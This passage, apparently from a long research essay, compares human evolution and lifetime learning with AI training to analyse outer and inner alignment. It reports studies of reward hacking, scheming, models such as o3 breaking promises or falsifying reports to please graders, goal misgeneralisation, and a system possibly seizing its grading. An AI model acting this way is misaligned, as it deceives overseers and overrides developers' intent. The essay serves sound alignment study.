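The evidence is a poor fit for the simplest version of the broken-link explanation, in which people want sex and contraception stopped it from producing children. Births fell too early for that, and couples went to too much trouble to avoid having children. The simplest version of the weak-desire explanation fits little better, since parents who spend eighteen years and much of their income on two children don't seem to lack interest in parenting.

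The evidence fits better with a set of drives that trade off children against everything else in a way that suited other conditions. When extra resources mostly meant extra food, these drives led people to have many children. Now that parents can spend almost any amount on schooling, the same drives lead them to have a few children and spend a lot on each. To have more descendants, people would need a drive for the number itself, since a stronger version of their existing parenting drive might only make them save more for university fees.

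If the exchange rate counts as part of the decomposition, as it arguably should, this moderately supports dynomight's conclusion that the main fault lay in the subgoals, even without counting the much larger gain that a few men miss by not donating sperm. We can be fairly confident that small families don't produce more descendants, because two studies looked for this benefit and didn't find it. The evidence that parents' willingness to invest keeps families small is weaker. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists long neglected rich countries because they assumed that people there don't maximise fitness, so much of the direct evidence on how these parents decide is fairly new.

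No fertility study could rule out the possibility that people have a desire for more children that is too weak. If a couple stop at two because they want to pay for piano lessons, their choice would count as evidence either for a weak desire or for the wrong subgoals.

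## Whether the human case is an outer or an inner failure

People who agree about what humans want and how many children humans have still disagree about whether the failure is outer or inner, because they compare human history with AI training in different ways.

Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution. In this "evolution matching", fitness is the objective, and the human brain, with its inborn drives, is the trained system. The AI researchers Steven Byrnes, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime. In this "lifetime matching", genes build a brain that can learn, along with inborn rewards such as the pleasure of sweetness. The trained system is the adult who has learned from those rewards.

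| In machine learning | Evolution matching | Lifetime matching |
|---|---|---|
| Objective or reward | Fitness | Inborn rewards, such as sweetness, relief from pain and approval |
| Training | Selection over many generations | Learning over one life |
| Trained system | A brain with inborn drives | An adult with learned desires |
| Outer misalignment | Doesn't arise, since there was no designer | Inborn rewards depart from fitness |
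| Inner misalignment | Drives depart from fitness | Learned desires depart from inborn rewards |

If evolution is compared to AI training, a drive for status is part of the trained system, so decomposition failure is inner misalignment. If learning within a person's lifetime is compared to training instead, the drive is part of the reward, and the failure is outer misalignment.

Neither comparison is perfect. The evolution matching makes every departure from fitness an inner failure, whatever brains are like. Under the lifetime matching, calling the departure an outer failure requires someone who wanted fitness and chose the rewards badly.

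Byrnes imagines a designer, a demigod called Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high fitness. She made them dislike injury and enjoy sweet food when hungry, tested them in Africa, and came back in 2025. She finds people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and nobody bidding their life savings to become a sperm donor. Byrnes admits that, because Ev is fictional, we can choose her exact aim, such as whether she would mind people replacing their DNA with some better molecule. But she would be surprised by what she found either way, and he thinks the designers of an AI system could be surprised in the same way.

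### Four cases

Checking how the behaviour scores on the training objective helps to classify a particular failure. If it scores well, the objective is at fault and the failure is outer, whereas a low score means that training didn't instil the objective and the failure is inner.

| Case | Evolution matching | Lifetime matching |
|---|---|---|
| Not donating sperm | Inner: the man passes up gene copies | Outer: no inborn reward responds to donating |
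| Using contraception | Inner: the couple have fewer children than they could raise | Mostly outer: sex is pleasant whether or not it leads to a child |
| Refusing a drug or wire that gives pure pleasure | Usually no failure, since the refusal protects health and family | Inner: the person turns down reward |
| Seeking status online | Inner, if it brings no extra copies | Outer if online approval sets off an inborn reward; inner if the person carries on without any |

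In the lifetime matching, contraception is mostly, but not entirely, an outer failure because people use it for different reasons. The couples of the 1880s who limited their families by abstaining gave up an inborn reward. If they did it to gain a respectable position, and respect is also an inborn reward, then their rewards were weighted wrongly against each other and the failure is still outer. If they did it out of a conviction that brought them no pleasure or approval, the failure is partly inner. Nobody has measured the rewards well enough to say which was more common.

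The status case is similarly hard to classify. If Byrnes is right that people have an inborn reward for approval, a stranger's praise on a forum can trigger it, and the reward is working as built. But someone who has stopped enjoying the forum and still checks it every hour is following a habit that the reward no longer explains.

Refusing pure pleasure differs from the other cases because the person departs from the inborn reward and leaves more gene copies as a result. Here, a flaw in what the person learned makes up for a flaw in the reward.

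### Refusing pure pleasure

A person who had learned to want reward itself would accept any safe way to stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly, which AI researchers call wireheading. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope imagines a button that would do this but would also kill a family member the person loves, and he expects that most people wouldn't press it. They would act on affections they learned earlier, even though the button offers more reward than those affections ever did.

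This is a thought experiment, but real behaviour supports the same conclusion. Many people avoid fentanyl although they know it would feel wonderful, and neuroscientists don't arrange pleasure-inducing electrodes for themselves, although they presumably could. Refusing fentanyl is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Addicts often end up miserable or dead, so someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime might also avoid it.

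Turner's example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade avoids that problem, since the soldier will receive no rewards after he dies. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that past rewards shaped the soldier's loyalty to his friends, and that this loyalty now motivates him without further rewards. A defender of the reward account could say that protecting friends has itself become rewarding. Turner concedes that this makes the evidence less clear. For example, he became fond of geese after playing a video game about a goose with his girlfriend, and he suspects that merely thinking about geese is now rewarding for him. But a moment of satisfaction could hardly outweigh the decades of ordinary pleasures the soldier gives up, so he still does not seem to be maximising reward.

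The best evidence on the other side is a case reported in 1986, which Turner also discusses. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and could control the current herself. The stimulation also gave her erotic pleasure. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on the finger she used. She also had several episodes of irregular heartbeat caused by the stimulation. Turner treats the case as a warning about what happens when someone does pursue the inborn reward effectively.

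Her case also limits what we can conclude from refusals. The people who turn down the wire have never felt it, and because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it, they have had no chance to learn to want it. The patient presumably also loved her family before the operation. So learned desires can lead people to refuse a reward they only know about, but those desires may not last if people keep receiving the reward.

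Whole societies may be less resistant than individuals. Byrnes points out that ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl all satisfy inborn rewards more directly than what came before them. Each generation grows up with the latest versions and learns its desires from them. If he is right, the inner misalignment that protects a person today might weaken over several generations, and flaws in the inborn rewards would then matter more.

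### Reasons to compare training with evolution

Yudkowsky claims that training a system on an exact objective doesn't put that objective inside the system. Fitness is a good example of such an objective because it is simple and selection applied it for a very long time. The inborn rewards are a poor example because nobody has a complete list of them, so it is hard to say whether a given person has failed to pursue them. Turner raises this difficulty himself, using the example of artificial sweeteners. Someone who drinks diet cola is pursuing the reward if it is the sensation, but has been misled if it is sugar.

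Selection also produced the inborn rewards themselves, so to Hubinger and colleagues they are part of what the search found.

Critics object that selection didn't shape anyone's mind directly, since genes only specify a brain that then learns. A commenter in one online debate calls this a nitpick, because selecting for something still failed to produce a creature that wants it. That reply is enough to show that such a mismatch can happen, but not to predict that it will happen in AI, since the extra learning step may have caused the mismatch.

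Hubinger and colleagues describe one such difference between human evolution and AI training. Early humans could sense food and pain but not DNA, so their genes would have had to encode a complete model of it. An AI system's training data may contain plenty of information about its objective, in which case this particular obstacle disappears.

### Reasons to compare training with a lifetime

Pope thinks the extra step matters a great deal. Selection adjusted the learning process and the reward circuits, which then produced a person's desires. He argues that once we know exactly how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has lived through, we can learn nothing more about their desires from the history of selection. Gradient descent shapes an AI system's thinking directly, much as experience shapes ours. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain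 or even a present-day neural network, and systems of very different sizes learn differently.

His other main argument is that humans evolved once, whereas billions of people have each grown up with slightly different genes and surroundings. In his thinking about how a trained system's goals relate to its objective, he gives human learning about 60 per cent of the weight, evolution about 4 per cent, and sources such as economics and machine learning experiments the remaining 36 per cent. He calls the figures "not very deeply considered", and in a later note he moves much of the weight to results from machine learning. Counting each person as a separate data point also overstates the evidence, because nearly all people share the same basic rewards. Their differences show how much people can vary under one reward system, but very little about how they would turn out under another.

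Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) asks how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can understand and work in new fields as people do. He says the evolution matching would need three things to be true:

- One algorithm searches automatically for another.
- The searching algorithm does the main design work, so that the programmers can't explain how the result operates.
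- The result can work alone once the search has finished, as a human can answer a question without waiting for natural selection.

Byrnes doubts that all three will hold. Engineers built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding machines over thousands of generations, and he expects them to write AGI's learning algorithm in the same way. Automatic search suits programs that are complicated but need little computing power to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they rest on fairly simple principles but can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. He also thinks AGI will have to keep learning while it works, as people do, since a person who stopped learning would be like an amnesiac and couldn't keep track of a conversation.

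Language models fit both matchings in part, so they don't settle which is better. Engineers wrote the algorithm that trains them, which fits the lifetime matching. But a finished model can answer questions without further training, and an automatic search produced its inner workings, which engineers struggle to explain. Those features fit the evolution matching. Byrnes grants that one could call a trained model such as GPT-3 a learning algorithm that a search discovered, though he doubts that it is the right kind for AGI. He expects very difficult inner alignment problems under either matching, and doesn't claim that his own comparison is reassuring.

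The lifetime matching is more useful for the decomposition argument. dynomight's two questions, about the choice of subgoals and about people's alignment to them, correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment within a lifetime. The high marks for status and self-protection then mostly suggest that learning works well, while the empty sperm banks suggest a problem with the rewards. Under the evolution matching, both learning and the rewards count as "inner", so the two can't be separated.

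### Turner's objection to the split

Turner thinks researchers should mostly stop dividing alignment into outer and inner parts. He objects to a plan that follows naturally from the division: write an objective that captures what people want, train the AI on it, and make the AI care about that objective and nothing else. He argues that this replaces one hard problem with two harder ones.

Suppose a designer wants an AI that makes diamonds, and sets its objective as the number of diamonds an expert thinks a plan will produce. If inner alignment works perfectly, the AI cares about the expert's estimate rather than about diamonds, so a plan that fooled the expert would satisfy it. The designer therefore has to find an expert whom a superintelligent system can't fool. Turner is 95 per cent confident that every such objective has weak points. He thinks inner alignment is no easier, because nobody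 has ever seen a mind that cares about only one objective. People care about their families, sex, art and much else.

Turner would rather treat reward as a chisel, which he says doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, although nobody wants a dog that constantly lifts its paws. The treat is useful because of the habit it builds. Similarly, a reward that would be disastrous if an AI pursued it to the limit might still, at the right stage of training, help produce an AI that cares about people.

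Turner's evidence comes from the lifetime matching. He argues that loyalty and altruism are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuits, so trying to eliminate inner failure would rule out the only known way that human-compatible values have formed. He puts the strength of this evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds against the usual approach. Someone who gave that approach a 50 per cent chance of being the right one would lower it to 33 per cent.

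Even one bit may overstate the evidence that evolution produces human-compatible values. Humans judge which values are human-compatible, so any process that produced humans would meet that standard. An AI developer is in Ev's position, and the process looks much worse from there because Ev's creations came to want things she hadn't planned.

Defenders of the split have conceded some of its limits. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, says that one generally can't tell by looking at a system which part of a problem is outer and which is inner. He uses the terms mainly to describe a two-step plan. Hubinger has written that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was the assumption that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and then a model that optimises for it.

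Hubinger's looser version requires only that the model have the goal the reward describes. Suppose a trainer watches an AI through a window and rewards it for reaching gold coins. The AI could fool the trainer by replacing the window with a video screen, but this doesn't matter if training has produced an AI that simply likes gold coins. Turner has little objection to this version, but he and Hubinger still disagree about how careful the trainer must be. Hubinger expects the trainer to need more varied examples to rule out a liking for silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

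A commenter on Turner's essay argues that training keeps producing situations the designer didn't foresee. If an AI hides a diamond where the scoring system can't detect it, and so gets no reward, its interest in diamonds may weaken. The commenter concludes that the reward must be accurate in the situations that actually come up, even if it needn't withstand every imaginable trick. Turner doubts this and asks why a more robust reward should be the natural remedy. Another commenter accepts that rewards shape a mind only indirectly, and concludes that designers have less control over the result than they thought.

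This last reply seems the strongest. Turner gives good reasons not to build a mind that cares only about its score, but it doesn't follow that the alternative is easier. He admits that nobody yet knows how a schedule of rewards turns into particular values. Even if his objection is right, "outer" and "inner" can still describe a failure after it has happened, just as a doctor can distinguish a wrong prescription from a patient not taking the pills without believing that every illness needs a prescription.

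### Repairing the reward or the learning

Suppose Ev wants the man who ignores sperm banks to start donating. In the lifetime matching, she should change his inborn rewards, perhaps so that he is delighted to find out he has a new biological child. Better learning wouldn't help, because he already pursues the rewards he has.

If we treat evolution as the training process and fitness as the objective, a designer can't improve the objective, because fitness already counts every child from a sperm donation. She has to change the training instead. She could run selection for thousands of generations in a world with sperm banks, and people might well acquire a drive to visit them. But this drive might be aimed at clinics rather than gene copies, and then the next invention would require another round of selection. The designer of the maze agent faces the same problem. Training it with doors of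 many colours would stop it from relying on red, but it might rely on some other feature that all the doors share.

The order of repairs matters too. If Ev improved people's learning so that they pursued their inborn rewards more faithfully, without first changing those rewards, more of them would end up like the patient with the electrode. Byrnes describes this as a dilemma for AI systems that learn as brains do. A system that predicts its rewards perfectly will find the idea of hacking its own reward very appealing, but one that predicts them imperfectly has, by definition, an inner misalignment. He would accept the imperfect prediction, since a designer doesn't want the hacking, whether or not it counts as misalignment.

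Some repairs affect both outer and inner alignment. If engineers could read an AI system's thoughts and make its reward depend on them, they could penalise a plan to hack the reward as soon as the system considered it. This would change the reward and also correct what the system learns to want. Byrnes thinks researchers should look for methods like this rather than expect separate solutions to the two problems.

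## Whether trained AI systems repeat the pattern

AI training differs from natural selection, so AI systems may avoid the mismatch seen in humans or go wrong in some other way. Critics of the comparison rely mainly on four differences between evolution and AI training, none of which rules out a similar failure. One of these differences, that language models can understand what their training rewards, also makes a quite different failure possible.

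### Four differences from evolution

Pope prefers to compare training with learning over a human lifetime, because selection changes genomes while gradient descent adjusts the network itself. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that ancestral and modern humans are like separate training runs in different environments, since everyone learns from birth onwards, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently. He therefore rejects the common comparison of ancestral humans to a system in training and modern humans to the same system in use.

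This objection weakens the decomposition argument less than it weakens other uses of the comparison. Both runs had the same inborn rewards, and none of them leads a modern man to donate to a sperm bank. A developer who reused an old reward to train a new system for a new job could get a similar result.

Evolution was also far slower than human learning. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion per 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Most animals' learning dies with them, but people pass some of theirs on. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thinks this gap explains the sudden growth of human abilities. He attributes the mismatch between human drives and fitness to a different cause, which is that selection shapes a learner that then learns for itself. To recreate the sudden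 growth in the same way, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, and thinks AI developers have as little to learn from it as other carmakers would from that company.

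The gap in speed explains why selection hasn't caught up with contraception, but a system can acquire the wrong goal without such a gap or a second level of learning. The maze agents described below did so through gradient descent alone.

A third difference is that developers can inspect a system, test it again and retrain it. How much this helps depends on whether the tests reveal the system's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of language models that recognised a test of their loyalties. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it gave the right answer for the reason the test was meant to detect.

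Finally, our distant ancestors had no concept of gene copies, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this makes such models fairly safe. He describes inborn drives as stand-ins for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. He argues that language models have no such drives because they have no body to keep alive. In his view, their goals come from the user's request, and they absorb human values from their training text.

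An agent can understand an aim without having it, though. Most educated people now know what gene copies are and still don't pursue them. A model that understands what its developers want can also understand what its grader rewards, and training could make it pursue either. Heylighen's description is a better fit for a model that has only learned to predict text than for one that has then practised tasks for reward.

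### Which motives training favours

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed the behavioural selection model to describe how training shapes an AI system's motives. Training responds to behaviour, whatever the motive behind it, so a motive gains influence over the system to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training selects.

Suppose a coding system has a motive to please the grader and another to write tidy code. They earn the same reward except in 2 per cent of tasks, where only untidy code scores. Pleasing the grader earns an average of 1 per task, and tidiness earns 0.98. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its average reward, then rescales the two influences to total 100 per cent. If the motive to please the grader starts with 1 per cent of the influence, it has 7 per cent after 100 rounds and 81 per cent after 300. But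 if working out what the grader rewards takes effort that reduces that motive's reward by 2 per cent, the advantage disappears. Gradient descent is much messier, but the example shows why a small difference in reward can matter over a long training run.

Three kinds of motive could do well:

| Candidate | What it aims at | Why training keeps it | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Whatever gets it selected, such as reward or the grader's approval | It adjusts to whatever scores well | Someone who wants gene copies and so applies to a sperm bank |
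| Schemer | Something else, in the long term | It behaves well now in order to gain power later | Someone who has many children so that they can spread a cause |
| Mixture of drives | Several things that went along with reward | Together they led to high scores in training | Most people |

The AI version of decomposition failure is a system that learns a mixture of drives instead of the goal it was trained for. For example, a coding assistant might learn to like passing tests, finishing quickly and getting thanked, without caring whether the software is any good. These drives could produce good software in training but stop doing so in a new job, much as the drives for sex and status stopped producing large families.

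The model does not determine which candidate wins when several score equally well. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that we should expect schemers because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well in training, while only a few goals would lead to good behaviour directly. But counting goals ignores how strongly training selects. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ suitable goals produce schemers for every one that does not. If each training step can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large run may have more than a million steps. Schemers also have to keep working out how good behaviour now will help them later, which takes effort. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals, understands its situation and is trained by standard methods.

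### If selection on humans continued

To help readers think about these candidates, Carlsmith imagines freezing human technology at its current level and letting selection act on people for a vastly longer time. He asks which of three types would come to dominate:

- people who value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake
- people who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible
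- people with long-term goals who spread their genes in order to gain power for those goals.

Carlsmith has no firm prediction. He thinks people today are most like the second type, although status and pleasure are poor substitutes for fitness and most people could easily have more descendants than they do. The second type also requires the smallest change, since people already want children and often care about their family line. But he finds the third type plausible too, and suspects that groups with very long-term aims would eventually prevail. Some of the groups that come closest to maximising reproduction already seem to him to fit this description.

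The third type may not need new genes, because a religious movement can teach its members to have large families for the sake of the faith, and their children can learn the same lesson. But for people to value gene copies as such, the genome would have to connect motivation to an abstract concept, and the difficulty of doing so is what made such a drive unlikely.

Carlsmith lists several ways the comparison between evolution and AI training is loose. For example, culture has its own effects on populations, and people have no clear equivalent of an AI system's chance to escape its developers. He says a closer analogy to machine learning would be selection acting directly on whole brains that already had all the relevant concepts.

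The thought experiment also suggests that humans are a poor guide to the drives an AI system will have at the end of a long training run. Humans learned how natural selection works only recently, and it has had little time to act on them since. A language model may understand how its training works with most of that training still ahead. The human case is therefore better evidence about the drives a system acquires before it understands its training than about those it has later.

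### Goals learned in games and mazes

Researchers showed in 2022 that trained agents can remain skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the main examples. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Other agents, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

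A third example is closer to decomposition failure. Agents needed keys to open chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, though they could use only half. Collecting keys had been a subgoal of opening chests, and the agents kept pursuing it after extra keys stopped helping.

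Each of these experiments tested one confusion, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns across many. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents were trained on one goal, and the other 96 were then trained on a second. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects with 100 attempts at each.

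The agents' training had not covered how to choose between two objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from the difference between the scores. This method works only if an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. If an agent prefers A to B by odds of 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, it should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

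The agents tended to pursue objects that resembled their goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. So the red door in Hubinger and colleagues' imaginary maze may be a slightly pessimistic example, since a real agent of this kind might well go to a blue door. But its choice would depend on which features its network learns most easily, not on what the designer intended.

After a second round of training, agents still valued features of their old goal that the new goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features. Reversing the order of the goals could considerably change an agent's final preferences. These results weaken the argument that developers can always retrain a system. They also resemble Yudkowsky's account of human drives, in which the ability to plan evolved late and served tastes that animals already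 had.

These agents were small networks whose only input was images of mazes. They could learn to pursue something correlated with the goal instead of the goal itself, but they had no representation of being trained, so they could not have become fitness-seekers.

### Following the developer or the grader

Language models do have information about training. Developers now give them extensive reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that keeps its promises during this training may be doing what its developers intend, or it may be doing what it predicts the grader will reward. Observers cannot tell which from its behaviour as long as both lead to the same actions.

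Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to pull the two apart:

1. They invent a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They have a language model write thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles and internal memos.
3. They train one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
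4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how AI models behave, so a model can't learn its behaviour from them by imitation. If the copies behave differently, each in line with its own version of the grader, then the model's beliefs about the grader are affecting its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it.

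| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares odds, because percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much further in that direction. Odds of 87 to 13 are about 68 times odds of 9 to 91. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

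The same pattern appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, late versions sided with the grader more than early versions did. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

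To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader. If the method itself is biased towards the grader, it will overstate how much any single model follows graders. The increase during training is safer evidence, because the same bias should affect early and late versions alike.

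Other evidence doesn't depend on invented documents. Early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on tasks designed to bring out this behaviour. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model disregarded the request because it had noticed that a grader rewarded even ones. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

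### What models learn from cheating

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to reward hack, which in coding usually means passing the tests without solving the problem. On a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the hacking version and 2 in the ordinary one. Learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, though Kimi K2.5 was still far from a pure fitness-seeker.

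*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that recent evidence suggests reward hacking generalises widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this independently, with four or five training runs in each condition, and found that models that learned to hack in a simple coding environment also behaved worse in unrelated tests of misalignment.

Two remedies reduced the harm. One was to close the loopholes so that cheating no longer earned reward. The other, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the cheating was allowed. Surprisingly, this worked even though the cheating still earned reward, probably because a model that cheats with permission learns something narrower than one that cheats against instructions. If so, the same rewarded behaviour can produce different motives depending on how the model understands it, and developers can influence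 that understanding in a way selection could not.

A third remedy, training models on invented documents meant to give them beliefs with a similar protective effect, failed. The models appeared to hold the beliefs, but hacking still made them more misaligned. Højmark and colleagues also rely on invented documents, so it is unclear how deep their models' beliefs went. The problem may be smaller for them, because they measured behaviour straight after training on the documents and didn't need the beliefs to survive further training.

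### Seeking selection too directly

The late version of o3 failed in almost the opposite way to people. People respond too weakly to selection pressures to produce what selection favours. They in effect went through a similar experiment when they learned that sperm banks spread genes, and hardly any of them changed what they did. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour dramatically when it learned that the grader rewarded something new, and its response to the grader overrode what its developers wanted.

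Most of the obstacles that kept people from wanting gene copies are much weaker for a language model. A model gets its reward at the end of a task, while a person's gene copies could be fully counted only after death. The model also already represents the concept of a grader, and it gets feedback on far more attempts than any parent could observe. Different motives can still produce the same behaviour, as they did among foragers, but a faulty grader gives fitness-seekers an advantage that people who wanted gene copies did not have in the ancestral environment.

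The late version of o3 seems to have acquired something close to its training objective, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that training a system hard on an exact objective doesn't make that objective the system's own goal. But his pessimism doesn't depend on this claim, because a system that seeks the grader's approval is dangerous wherever the grader is wrong or absent. Højmark and colleagues add that, in an extreme case, such a system might try to take control of the grading.

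The two failures also need different treatment. Training a maze agent on blue doors penalises it for seeking red things. A fitness-seeker isn't penalised in the same way by wider training, because it works out what each new grader rewards and does that. Punishing it for a lie may teach it only that this grader checks for lies. The better solution is to make graders reward what developers want, and to look for evidence of motives outside graded behaviour.

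It is too early to say that AI systems in general are fitness-seekers. The method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it for some later purpose, since both try to satisfy the grader while its judgement matters. A model with a mixture of drives, including a strong wish for approval, might also look much the same. Højmark and colleagues stress that the tendency can depend on the situation. A model might act on ordinary habits in conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training, so one system could show both failures.

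### Selection among ideas

A system that has good motives at the end of training might lose them if it learns from other systems. dynomight imagines robots talking on forums, where a message urging them to copy their code to more servers would spread more than one urging them to please their owners, because robots that accepted it would make more copies of themselves, and so of the message. Such ideas would push AI systems away from the goal the developer chose, whereas ideas that encourage people to have children push them towards what selection favours.

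An idea, like a gene, can spread without any drive to do so. Its spread depends on whether the systems that hold it do more to pass it on, so Heylighen's point that language models have no drive to preserve themselves doesn't answer this worry.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied a related process, in which simulated models are selected by an alignment test. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models that do better on the test leave more descendants, as when developers build new models from successful ones. A belief is deceptive if it scores well on the test but has negative value.

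In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between test score and true value. The share is 25 per cent if the test is useless (ρ = 0), about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. After selection with a useless test, the share rose to about 35 per cent. With a perfect test it stayed at zero.

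Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent at the end. Part of the rise may come from how he counted deceptive beliefs. The neutral group is centred close to zero on both value and test score, so many of its beliefs probably had slightly negative value and a slightly positive test score, and would have counted as deceptive from the start.

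Improving the test's ability to detect true value lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Eicher got the best result by doing both and letting new beliefs appear at random. The deceptive share then fell by 9 percentage points and true value rose, with no clear loss in test scores.

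The simulation supports the general point that selection on an imperfect measure can preserve harmful beliefs, but it doesn't test dynomight's prediction. In the simulation, beliefs spread because models that held them did well on a test, and the beliefs didn't affect how eagerly a model passed them on. Dynomight's forum has no test, so a better test would help there only if developers also controlled which messages their systems read and repeated.
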